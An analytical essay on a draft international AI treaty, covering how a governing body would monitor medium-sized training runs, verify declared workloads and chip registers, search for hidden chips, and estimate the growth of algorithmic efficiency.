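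Most of the information in this system comes from the report and the checkpoints, while the signatures add control. A treaty could therefore keep the full report and the whitelist but let training begin after two weeks unless an inspector objected in writing on one of a few grounds, such as missing data, an unlisted method, or an estimate of computation that did not match the code. The MIRI draft already has a presumption of approval for sales of AI chips between member states and requires 14 days' notice before anyone moves them. A similar rule for training would give the governing body almost as much information and be much harder to abuse, but inspectors could no longer stop a run that met all the formal requirements and still looked alarming. Governments as worried as the drafters might refuse to give up that power, but less worried governments would have good reason to prefer the limited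 version.

### What other designs would tell the governing body

Miotti's treaty of 2023 would leave the Canadian run to Canadian regulators. The treaty suggests several safeguards, including a prediction of the model's dangerous capabilities. Regulators could compare that prediction with the finished model to learn how well developers understand their own methods. Canada would have to report evidence of dangerous AI development and any insights about dangerous capabilities, but not the run itself. Governments would also share information about AI capabilities "in good faith", which leaves a lot to their judgement. If the hospital model seemed harmless, other countries might never hear of it. At the yearly review of the thresholds, they would know fairly well where the world's chips were and have some warnings about alarming models, but perhaps little information about ordinary training.

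Under *A Narrow Path*, the run would be far too small to need a licence, because regulation of training starts at 10^25 FLOP. But the company's 128 H100s would slightly exceed the limit on cluster speed, so the operator would need a licence for the hardware. The authority would then know about the cluster, but not necessarily about the hospital model. For larger projects, it could make detailed reports a condition of the licence, which would tell it a lot about the most powerful models. It would know less about how quickly small runs were catching up with them.

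Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Above a threshold, developers would undergo audits of their models, information security and risk management. An international network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies like the British one, would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Under this design the institutes must justify stopping a project, whereas under MIRI's the developer must obtain consent before starting. The governing body would get good information about what models can do and how carefully companies protect them, but would learn less about why a model had improved unless the auditors also read the training code.

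Some proposals are stricter than MIRI's in this range. Scholefield and colleagues describe a treaty proposed by Tolga Bilge under which a joint international laboratory would develop models above 10^23 FLOP, with a complete ban starting at 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Member states would have full information about these models because their own laboratory would have built them. But the laboratory would be the only place where people could legally gain experience at that scale, and its staff might not notice if researchers elsewhere found a much more efficient method.

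The lightest design is notification, in which a developer or government announces a run without needing approval. Scher and colleagues make this the second of six stages in a gradual path towards their proposed treaty. They present the path as a hypothetical scenario, not a recommended plan. At this stage, the United States and China would give each other advance notice of deployments and training runs above agreed thresholds. Once a year they would also exchange confidential information about their most consequential systems, including each system's purpose, capabilities and hardware, but not its parameters or algorithms. Other countries could voluntarily report how many data centres and large models they have.

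During the negotiations in the third stage, they would also test ways to check what chips are doing. The full treaty, with its reports and signatures, would take effect only in the fourth stage. In the last two stages, the time gained would go first to safety research and eventually to building superintelligence safely.

Notification would tell both governments how many large runs were taking place, roughly where, and whether they were getting bigger. Together with the annual exchange, it would also give each government the other's account of what the resulting systems could do. Without code or data, they could not tell whether a system had improved because of better methods or more computation. The early notifications concern "major" runs, many of which the final treaty would ban, so officials could reach the fourth stage with no practice in handling medium-sized ones. They could get some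 practice if the second stage also covered medium-sized runs, at first with only a short form to fill in.

### How many runs there would be

No published count covers exactly the range from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP. The closest, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), counts at least 324 models that were probably trained with more than 10^23 FLOP by May 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models exceeded 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025. Subtracting leaves roughly 225 to 275 models between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, the upper part of the monitored band.

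Epoch AI's survey counted 81 confirmed and 86 possible models above 10^23 FLOP over several years, most of them recent. Only two appeared in 2020, compared with over 40 in 2023. The total had nearly doubled by May 2025, and a reasonable guess is that developers were then publishing about 100 models a year in the upper part of the band. Data on the lower part, from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP, are sparser. Smaller runs are cheaper, so there should be more of them, but developers publicise them less. If the lower part produces between one and three times as many models as the upper part, the whole band comes to 200 to 400 published models a year, and more by now.

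Forecasts don't narrow this down much. Epoch AI's median projection is about 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and over 200 by 2030, but a ban at 10^24 FLOP would prevent any more models that large. The projection also counts only models that are prominent for reasons such as wide use or many citations. Fewer than half of the 324 models above 10^23 FLOP were prominent enough to count, and Epoch AI warns that the total number of published models above that threshold could easily be four times its projection.

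The technical body would have to handle more than the published models. Epoch AI compiles its databases from public information (*Data on AI Models*), so they leave out models that companies keep private. Even for well-known models, the amount of computation is often a guess. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* has a separate category for models such as Anthropic's Claude 3, whose developers did not release enough details for an estimate. Epoch's projection also counts DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as one model because R1 was trained from V3, but the treaty would treat the later training as a separate run. Failed attempts and rehearsals for a larger run would also need reports if they exceeded 10^22 FLOP.

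If there were five reportable runs for every published model, 300 published models a year would mean 1,500 reports, or six every working day. If each run kept one American and one Chinese inspector busy for ten working days, and an inspector worked 220 days a year, each country would need about 70 inspectors. With fifty reportable runs for every published model, each would need about 700. Two big governments could manage even the larger number, but the inspectors would have to read training code and recognise unfamiliar methods, and people who can do that are scarce and well paid.

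The treaty would change the number of runs. Companies that would otherwise train at 10^25 FLOP might train just below 10^24 instead, adding to the runs awaiting approval. The restrictions on research would remove one reason for running experiments, and the wait for approval would discourage other runs. Hardware would hardly limit the number. A data centre with 10,000 H100s can perform 10^22 operations in about 17 minutes, so a single site could complete more than 80 reportable runs in a day. Inspectors could not review that many separately. Because the draft treats a large search for the best settings as a training run, a developer might be able to report hundreds of similar trials together, as long as their combined computation stayed below the ban threshold.

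## How reports are checked against the chips

The Canadian company's report is of little use unless the company trained the model it described, with the code and data it submitted. The technical body would also want to know whether anybody had trained something else, on those chips or elsewhere, without reporting it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates the two problems because they require different evidence. Inspectors can compare the records of a declared run with the chips and the finished model, but an undeclared run has no records and could take place in a facility they visit every day or one they have never heard of.

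### Watching chips at work

Article VII of the MIRI draft requires states to accept continuous verification of what the chips in declared facilities are doing. Possible methods include inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, mechanisms inside the chips, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Operators may also have to declare their workloads, and the technical body could re-run some of them.

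Most of these chips would be running existing models for customers, which is legal. Training currently needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so Scher and colleagues suggest that slow network cables could keep a site from training anything large. This would not help with the Canadian company, whose cluster has to be capable of training, so inspectors there need to know which training run the chips are carrying out.

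A chip's power use varies with its work, so it offers one clue to whether a report is accurate. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests a monitor that tries to recognise declared work from the current feeding a GPU, the type of processor in most AI clusters. The monitor worked when its reference recordings covered every declared workload, but failed when they missed one. In one case the verifier could see that something was wrong. In the other, the faulty monitor raised no more alarms on declared work than a working one, so nobody would have noticed the fault. The monitor also can't tell what undeclared work is, because hidden training, honest training and work unrelated to AI all received similar scores. An alarm would therefore justify questioning the operator but would not prove a violation.

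Inspectors could also check reports against network traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records a timestamp and a hash (a short digital fingerprint that changes if the data changes) of everything entering or leaving a data centre. If inspectors later asked, the operator would have to show that its declared workloads matched the recorded traffic. The device is still a schematic design, and a match would show that the declaration was accurate but not that the work was legal.

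If the technical body cannot tell what some chips are doing, the draft requires the operator to switch them off and inspectors to verify that they stay off. Monitoring that is known to be poor would therefore mostly harm legal users. An undetected monitoring failure is more dangerous because the chips would stay on.

Military and intelligence data centres may allow foreign inspectors less physical access and rely more on automated checks, because governments would want to protect secrets. This would replace physical inspection, the most mature method, with the least mature ones at the sites that rivals would distrust most.

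### Re-running a declared workload

The basic procedure comes from Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, which proposes a way to check training without revealing a company's model or data. It has five steps:

1. During training, firmware (the built-in software that controls a chip) occasionally records a snapshot of the part of the model in the chip's memory.
2. The company keeps a transcript of the run, with the training data, the settings and regular checkpoints.
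3. Inspectors choose a random sample of chips and retrieve their logs.
4. For each snapshot, the company provides the matching transcript. Both the snapshot and the transcript can be in hashed form.
5. The company and the inspectors jointly verify that training again from the transcript would produce the parameters in the snapshot.

The last step shows that the transcript accurately describes how the parameters were produced, provided that no other valid transcript could have led to them. Inspectors can then use the transcript to calculate how much computation the training used and to check the training method. The snapshots link the transcript to particular chips. A snapshot that matched no transcript would suggest undeclared training on those chips.

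Inspectors could check the records by re-running only part of the training. The Canadian run takes about 219 hours, so if the company saved a checkpoint every hour, the transcript would have 219 segments. Each segment starts from a checkpoint, so inspectors could re-run any of them separately. Re-running 20 random segments would take about 9% of the original computation. If the records were false for 22 of the 219 hours, the inspectors would have about an 89% chance of picking at least one false segment. If they were false for a single hour, the chance would be only 9%, but an hour adds little to the total computation.

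Checking even many runs would take a manageable amount of computing. If the technical body received 1,500 reports a year, the lower of the two workloads estimated earlier, and the average run was as large as the Canadian one, checking 9% of each run would require about 440 H100s running all year, which is a small data centre by current standards.

Making the result trustworthy is harder. Repeating the same training on the same data may not give identical parameters, because chips can add numbers in a different order and round them differently, so somebody must decide how close a match has to be. The two governments also need a computer that neither suspects the other of altering. Baker and colleagues propose small clusters that both sides can physically secure, but these still have to be built. They also consider it an open problem to detect code and data designed to make a partial re-run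 misleading.

Monitored runs under the MIRI draft could use a simpler version of Shavit's design. Much of the difficulty in that design comes from keeping the model and data secret from inspectors, and the draft's technical body would already have access to both. The body could re-run segments of training without any new chip firmware. But without the firmware's snapshots, it would need another way to find out what else the chips had done.

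One way to check reports is to add up all the declared work and compare it with the total the chips appear to have done, judging by their power use. An estimate accurate to within 1% could still miss a banned training run. At a site with 100,000 H100s, 1% is the output of 1,000 H100s, which could reach the ban threshold in less than twelve days. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson et al., 2026) found that a verifier who can re-run the declared work can put a much tighter upper limit on how much computation could be hidden. In simulations, the method could also detect training hidden among declared uses of finished models.

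### Which methods are ready

| Method | What it can show | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | Which chips are present and whether they are on | Ready |
| Cameras and seals | Whether anyone has moved or altered equipment | In routine use at nuclear sites |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | What staff know about undeclared work | Nearly ready, but effectiveness is uncertain |
| Power measurements | Whether power use fits the declared work | Research, with early tests and simulations |
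| Network recording | Whether traffic fits the declared work | Research, with designs on paper |
| Re-running workloads | Whether the records explain the finished model | Procedure known, but not yet secure against a determined state |
| Mechanisms inside chips | Which code the chip ran | Basic security features exist, but not a version that could resist a state |

The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites. Mechanisms inside chips that could withstand a state trying to cheat secretly have yet to be developed. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that this would take two to five years, and they had seen no significant progress in the year after the estimate was published.

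Baker and colleagues think states could eventually have six largely independent ways to verify an agreement, three technical and three relying on people. But they expect that it will be possible to get around the technical ones until there is substantial progress. Their working paper, which draws on 18 expert interviews, considers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. The Canadian company's project, with 128 chips for nine days, is far smaller.

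The proposals also differ on which methods to use. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that seven include on-site inspectors, but only three include re-running workloads. In their classification, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Ben Harack and colleagues at Oxford, includes inspectors but not re-running, and relies on cryptographic proof of training, cameras, and monitoring inside and outside the chips.

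AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic about simple methods, arguing that inspectors who work alongside staff, question them and examine the hardware could make it extremely difficult to hide an unapproved run. This is plausible where inspectors are present every day, especially in a small data centre, but they must first know where the data centre is.

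### The register and new chips

Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each state would have to give the technical body a register of its covered chip clusters, meaning those above the 16-chip limit. The register lists the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. States must update it at least every 90 days. Between updates, any transfer of AI chips needs the technical body's approval, and inspectors may watch the move. Broken chips stay under the same rules until the technical body certifies their destruction, so nobody can remove chips from the register just by declaring them broken.

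Inspectors can compare the register with reports on training runs. For example, if the Canadian company reported finishing its nine-day run in three days, it would have to explain where the extra computing power came from.

The draft also calls for keeping chips in few enough places for inspectors to monitor. Large data centres could stay where they are, but the drafters expect clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents to move into larger facilities, where their owners would use them remotely. The Canadian company's chips would probably move too.

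The drafters' own schedule for finding clusters runs past the 120-day deadline. They expect authorities to find clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but the remaining covered clusters only by the second year. Many states would therefore miss the deadline even if they were honest. This delay matters because a cluster of just under 100 H100s could reach the ban threshold in about four months, or five times between day 100 and the end of the second year. A later deadline for small clusters would at least separate slow states from dishonest ones, although Scher and colleagues warn that staged deadlines would also give states more time to hide chips.

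New chips are easier to track than old ones. The technical body would monitor new chips from the factory through testing, packaging and sale to installation in a declared facility. Any factory it could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Only three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory that advanced AI chips need, so inspectors could also count the memory made there. China's developing chip industry makes monitoring somewhat harder, but Scher and colleagues still consider it quite feasible for existing production.

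Tracking production would not cover chips that companies have already sold. Shavit warned in 2023, when the stock was far smaller than it is now, that hundreds of thousands of AI chips were in circulation, that many lacked the necessary security features, and that governments might be unable to locate some of them. Because of these older chips, nobody can reliably detect training runs below a certain size.

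### Finding hidden chips

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three sub-problems: keeping monitored facilities within the rules, keeping new chips out of unmonitored hands, and finding existing chips that nobody declared. They conclude that the search for hidden chips fails first as violations require less computation. Monitoring and tracking handle chips individually, so they can still work when a violation requires fewer chips, though at a higher cost. Searches depend on visible signs, which weaken as facilities get smaller.

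Public knowledge of where AI chips are and who owns them is incomplete. Epoch AI has catalogued facilities that hold about 3 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, or 15%. It looked only for large facilities, so a broader search would find more. It has traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. It attributes about 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

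A margin of a million chips is too large for MIRI's thresholds. If the chips were as fast as H100s and somebody could use them together, they would reach the ban threshold in about 17 minutes. They are presumably spread across many places, and many are probably in ordinary commercial use, but chip counts alone cannot rule out a serious violation.

Satellites are reliable only down to about 10,000 H100s because a data centre of that size, which uses about 10 megawatts, needs cooling equipment that looks unusual on its building. At a tenth of that power, the equipment resembles what hotels and hospitals use. A facility with 100 H100s fits inside a 12-metre container and needs no distinctive cooling. In the analysis behind the 10-megawatt figure, a computer program that searched satellite images found every sampled data centre above that size and missed all four below it, though four is a very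 small sample. Koopmanschap and Barten add that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But MIRI's limit is 16 chips, so the agencies would have to find sites more than 600 times smaller than those satellites can reliably detect.

MIRI's treaty would use sales records to find smaller clusters, but those records would miss smuggled chips. The drafters think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

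If governments tracked new chips successfully, they would need to search only for chips that existed when the treaty began. Those chips would gradually wear out. Shavit also expected old chips to matter less as newer ones became faster. MIRI's restrictions on chip research would weaken that effect, because a hidden H100 would keep more of its value if nobody could legally design a much better chip.

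Koopmanschap and Barten are confident about the other two sub-problems partly because they assume that MIRI's monitoring arrangements are technically sufficient. They rely on a complete shutdown if the arrangements leave doubt. A shutdown would stop illegal training, but it would also end legal training, and the governing body could no longer learn from it. The paper does not examine how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, which is probably the hardest political question. It also leaves out legal obstacles, the response to a violation, and training on consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors.

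### Challenge inspections

A state with credible information about a suspicious site in another member state could request a challenge inspection. Once the Executive Council called for one, the host would have to grant access within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials could watch the site and inspect people and vehicles leaving it. Each state would face at most 20 challenge inspections a year unless the Council changed the limit.

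Twenty challenge inspections a year would be useful for testing specific suspicions but not for searching a country. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide that use more than 0.1 megawatts, enough to run about 100 H100s. At that rate, inspecting all the sites in a country with 1,000 of them would take 50 years, so inspectors would first need other evidence to identify the right building.

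The Council must approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. Even after approval, the inspected state and the requesting state must both accept the inspectors, although the technical body would keep lists of approved people to make this easier. The 24 hours start only when the Council decides, and the draft sets no deadline for the decision. Canada could delay or obstruct an inspection by objecting to the inspectors, but without a seat on the Council it could not veto one.

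This is a serious weakness, because the United States and China are the states most capable of running a large secret project. The drafters modelled challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the convention has the opposite default, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its Executive Council votes against it. An AI treaty with a two-member Council could not copy that rule directly, but it could deny the inspected state a vote. Either government might refuse to sign a treaty with that provision.

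A veto would not necessarily protect a state that was cheating. Baker and colleagues note that other states could presume a violation if a state refused to cooperate, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. The United States and China would also keep using their own intelligence services. But a government might refuse an inspection because the building contained unrelated military secrets, and its rival would then be more suspicious but still not know what was inside.

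### Training across many small sites

The 16-chip limit is weakest against methods that let distant sites train one model together, and developers have already used such methods at a moderate scale. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect publicly trained a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using computers on three continents. By the formula C = 6 × N × D, this took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is inside MIRI's monitored band but well below the ban threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) count these methods among the trends that make any threshold harder to enforce, but they don't estimate how quickly the methods are improving.

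If these methods keep improving, a limit on the size of each site will no longer limit the size of a training run. Lowering the limit from 16 chips to 8 would double the number of sites needed for a run of a given speed, but each site would be even harder to find. MIRI's research restrictions could slow further improvement, but methods already published would remain available. Governments would have to depend more on sales records and people who knew about the project.

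The draft could make better use of those records by registering chips by owner as well as by site. As written, it would not require a company with 16 H100s in Toronto and 16 in Vancouver to declare either group if the two groups never worked together. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a global registry with identity checks on buyers and location checks on chips after sale. A treaty could go further and require anyone who owned more than 16 H100-equivalents in total to declare all of them. This seems realistic for most chips, since Epoch AI traced more than three-quarters of them to an owner but found the buildings for only 15%. Owners who bought through smugglers would still be missing from the register.

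## How reports could reveal capability growth and its causes

A verified report shows how a developer trained a model and how much computation that took, but not what the model can do. Article XIII of the MIRI draft therefore lets the technical body test any model produced by declared training, including further training of an older model. The body would choose the methods, and its own officials would run the tests at its facilities or on monitored chip clusters.

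Scher and colleagues want the tests to show how capable models trained with a given amount of computation have become, including any gains made despite the ban on research. Officials could also check whether models were becoming dangerous in particular fields, search training data for signs that a developer was preparing a model to automate AI research, and look for unexpected behaviour.

Article XIII covers only models from declared training. For years after a treaty took effect, the most capable models in legal use would probably be older ones that nobody had declared. The body would need to test those too, as a baseline for new models. It could download the openly released ones, but it would need the owners' cooperation for the rest, since the article gives it no right to demand access.

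### Effective compute

A new model may be better than an old one because its developer used more computation, or because the developer had better methods or data. Researchers combine these in one quantity, effective compute:

E = A × C

Here C is the computation in FLOP, and A is the efficiency of the methods and data relative to a base year, in which A equals 1. E is the computation a developer would have needed in the base year to get the same result. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, growth in log E equals growth in log C plus growth in log A.

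Suppose a run of 9 × 10^23 FLOP in the treaty's first year produces a model that scores 60% on a programming test. Two years later, a run of 10^23 FLOP produces a model with the same score. Both models have the same effective compute, so A has risen from 1 to 9, or threefold a year. If a developer then used the newer methods in another run of 9 × 10^23 FLOP, the treaty would permit it, but the run's effective compute would be 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP, about eight times the ban threshold by first-year standards.

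Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) made this calculation for 2014 to 2023 in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They estimate that the computation used in training runs grew about a million-fold (6 powers of ten) and efficiency about 22,000-fold (4.3 powers of ten). They warn that the efficiency figure is a naive extrapolation, because they never directly observed a gain that large.

A treaty would make the calculation easier in two ways. Training runs have grown while methods improved, so researchers struggle to separate the two effects. A ban threshold would hold the largest legal run at 10^24 FLOP, so better results at that size would have to come from A. The body would also know C from the code, while outside researchers often have to guess it.

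Ability is harder to measure than computation. Models soon get nearly everything right on a test that was difficult when it came out, and the test then can't distinguish between them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models and tests on a common scale with this formula:

score = σ(s × (ability − difficulty))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and the slope s measures how steeply scores on a test rise with ability. A computer finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the 1,324 known scores of 179 models on 38 tests. GPT-4's estimated ability was 1.60 and GPT-5's was 2.65. On a test with a difficulty of 1.60 and a slope of 1, GPT-4 should score 50% and GPT-5 about 74%.

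This method can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests. A treaty body that had to replace its tests many times over several decades would need something similar. But a single number hides specialisation. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicted on a programming test, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on a test with images. A model could be average overall but unusually good at biology, so the body should keep a separate scale for each ability of concern.

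### Separating code from data

A rise in A does not show what caused it. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues could not tell whether developers had found better data or had learned to make better use of the data they had, because published results don't separate the two. The technical body could find out by experiment, since it would have access to both the code and the data of monitored runs. The MIRI draft contains no such procedure. The following illustration uses invented numbers.

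Staff would choose a typical run from the treaty's first year and one from its third. They would then train four models at 10^22 FLOP each, combining the old and new code with the old and new data. They would also train the old combination at several larger sizes, to learn how its score rises with computation. If the model with new code and new data scored as well as the old combination did at 9 × 10^22 FLOP, the efficiency gain would be ninefold. The four results might look like this:

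| Efficiency gain | Old data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Old code | 1 | 6 |
| New code | 2 | 9 |

The new code alone doubles efficiency, and the new data alone raises it sixfold. Together they raise it ninefold rather than twelvefold, because their benefits overlap. For example, the new code might be better at learning from messy text, which matters less once the text is clean. The credit for each change therefore depends on which is counted first. Code contributes a factor of 2 if counted first and 1.5 if counted second, while data contributes 6 or 4.5. The geometric averages are about 1.7 for code and 5.2 for data, which multiply to 9. Inspectors who saw this result would focus more on how developers select and generate text than on their algorithms.

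Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found such an overlap in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They measured several improvements to language models separately and then together. Multiplying the separate gains gave a factor of 21.7, but the combined improvements achieved only 7.9.

At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 1,000 H100s could run the whole experiment in a few days, since a training run would take less than three hours at 10^22 FLOP and about 25 hours at 9 × 10^22. A fair comparison would take longer, because each of the four combinations needs its own settings, such as how far each step shifts the parameters, and staff would have to try several. Engineers who know the new code well may run the old code badly, which would exaggerate the progress. Gundlach and colleagues mention a simple training algorithm that researchers long considered inherently inferior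 for transformers, until later work with the right settings found only a very small gap.

They would also need powers that the draft does not clearly provide. Because the draft protects the data against copying, they would have to retrain at the developer's facility or on a secure system. The old data would also have to exist two years later, so a treaty meant to provide this evidence should require developers to preserve the code and data from a sample of runs.

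### How fast efficiency has grown

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues produced the estimate behind the MIRI draft's assumption of a threefold gain each year. They started from a formula for a model's error in predicting text:

L = L₀ + a/N^α + b/D^β

"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" uses a formula in which a model's error falls towards a floor as the numbers of parameters and training tokens increase. To represent better methods, the formula lets each parameter and each token count for more every year. The paper fits about 90 versions of the formula to data on 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and tests how well each version predicts models left out of the fit. In the preferred version, the computation needed for a given error halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval about 5 to 14 months), a gain of a little less than threefold per year.

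Erdil and Besiroglu had earlier found a similar rate for image recognition in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), with efficiency doubling about every nine months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a forum post, lists two more estimates for language models that are close to this rate. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about fourfold a year, and an analysis of open-model prices gave about threefold after allowing for cheaper hardware. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because prices and training runs measure different things.

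Studies of newer models have found faster growth. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that Ho, Denain and colleagues found growth of about sixfold a year with their main method, ranging from twofold to fiftyfold across model families, and tenfold and twentyfold with their other methods. Its best guess for all training is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold.

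MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) has the highest estimate. It uses models from 2023 to 2025 to estimate how quickly developers learned to match a level of ability with less computation. For each level, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less computation than any earlier model. The median line gives a 16-fold gain a year, and a weighted average gives about 60-fold. The forecast for the following year is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

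| Estimate | Basis | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated to cover 2012–2023 | 2.1 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Text prediction by 231 models, 2012–2023 | About 3 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Combined test scores | About 6 (2 to 50) |
| Epoch AI | One researcher's judgement, all training | About 10 (2 to 50) |
| MIRI | Cheapest models at each level, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 |

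Which of these rates is right matters a great deal for a treaty. An ability that now requires a run at the ban threshold would be achievable with unreported runs in a little over four years at threefold a year, two years at tenfold, and about 18 months at twentyfold. Aaron Scher, the draft treaty's first-named drafter, made the twentyfold forecast only a month after the draft.

### Why the estimates differ

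Part of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. The threefold figure covers only a model's initial training, and the data end in 2023. Since then, developers have made large gains by further training models to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI's list includes an estimate that early reasoning models gained as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times the computation. Public data on post-training are too limited to estimate reliably how fast it improves models each year.

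The MIRI analysis also measures catching up, which means reproducing an ability that somebody has already achieved. This may be easier than advancing the best models at the same rate, since followers know the goal is possible and can often learn from the leader's work. A treaty body would care most about catching up, because it would want to know how small a training run could reproduce a dangerous ability that now takes a large one.

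All these estimates are less reliable when data are scarce. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training computation. Treating that as a month's progress and extrapolating to a year would imply a 244-million-fold gain in efficiency. Epoch AI uses this absurd result to show the danger of basing an estimate on a few models. The technical body could have hundreds of reports a year, with the exact computation used for each model, and would be much less likely to mistake a difference between two companies for a trend.

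Such differences also affect the statistical models. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, which is false. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias the result substantially, and Epoch AI acknowledges that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of their estimate. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that a leading company can keep its data and inventions from the rest of the industry. The body should therefore publish separate rates for the best runs and for ordinary ones. If only the best runs improved quickly, some developer would probably have secret data or methods worth investigating.

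The level of ability chosen for the comparison can also change how much of the improvement is attributed to better methods. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that an easy target makes better methods look unimportant, because early developers could reach it just by using more computation. With a hard target, the old methods might need an enormous amount of computation, so nearly all the improvement appears to come from new methods. The body could fix several targets in advance and report the result for each, to avoid selecting whichever result suited a government.

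A simple comparison supports a rate of several times a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much computation to train as GPT-3 but does much better on a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI calculates a yearly gain of two to five times from this and similar models. The body could learn of such a gain from tests alone, but it could not tell from the scores whether the gain came from data or code.

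### Better data, or a few methods that reward scale

The high estimates are hard to reconcile with the visible changes in developers' methods. DeepSeek released V3 almost six years after OpenAI released GPT-2. If efficiency had grown tenfold each year, V3's methods would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, but Epoch AI points out that the two models' algorithms are not very different.

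Better data could account for much of the gap. Developers used to train on fairly raw web text, but now they filter it heavily, choose the mixture carefully and add material written by other models. Some companies spend billions of dollars on data. But measured gains from older public datasets are smaller. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP in which most historical web datasets were within a factor of three of one another, although the creators of one newer dataset claimed a tenfold gain. Gundlach and colleagues did no data experiments of their own.

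Researchers removed recent algorithmic improvements from a small transformer one at a time and found that most had reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. They then trained transformers and an older design, the LSTM, at increasing sizes, and the transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a fairly easy level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

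Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP and estimate a total gain of 3,360 times over the LSTM. They attribute a factor of 352 to the switch to transformers, 3.7 to a better ratio of data to parameters, and 2.6 to everything else they included. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might be only 20 times. If this is right, much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady stream of inventions came from two changes whose benefits grew as developers used more computation.

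The larger figure applies almost exactly at MIRI's reporting threshold, so it concerns the size of run that the technical body would see. But it comes from experiments on models with at most 29 million parameters. Epoch AI notes that these experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP, and below 10^17 for the LSTM, so applying the results to monitored runs means extrapolating the LSTM's trend by about five orders of magnitude. This makes the number 352 less certain than the finding that the advantage grows with size.

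The measured rate also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that use only some of their parameters for each token. These models' efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but it stays at a constant factor of two when compared with ordinary transformers, so the growth rate is zero. A body that kept using a ten-year-old baseline could report rapid progress when developers had invented nothing, so it should compare new runs with recent ones, at the same amount of computation.

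### Whether medium runs predict large ones

If gains depend on scale, E = A × C is too simple, because A changes with C. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme alternative, which in the present notation is:

E = min(A, C) × C

Better methods help here only if there is enough computation to exploit them. If methods (A) are at 10 and computation (C) is at 100, in arbitrary units, effective compute (E) is 1,000, and doubling A doubles E. But if C is only 5, E is 25, and doubling A doesn't change it. If progress works this way, a ban on large runs would also slow the growth in effective compute. Gundlach and colleagues similarly write that regulatory limits on computation could substantially slow algorithmic progress.

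*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also suggests that developers may have found methods that favour large runs because they were doing large runs. Under a treaty, anyone still doing research would have a strong reason to look for methods that work well at 10^22 or 10^23 FLOP. Past experience is therefore weak evidence that progress in the monitored band would be slow.

Small experiments can mislead developers about large ones. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI used small experiments to work out how to divide additional computation between a bigger model and more data, and they recommended too little data. The mistake made almost no difference at the sizes they had tested, but it wasted a lot of computation as runs grew. A team at DeepMind corrected it in 2022. Small experiments can also make new ideas look too promising. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.5,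 saying that many inventions "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

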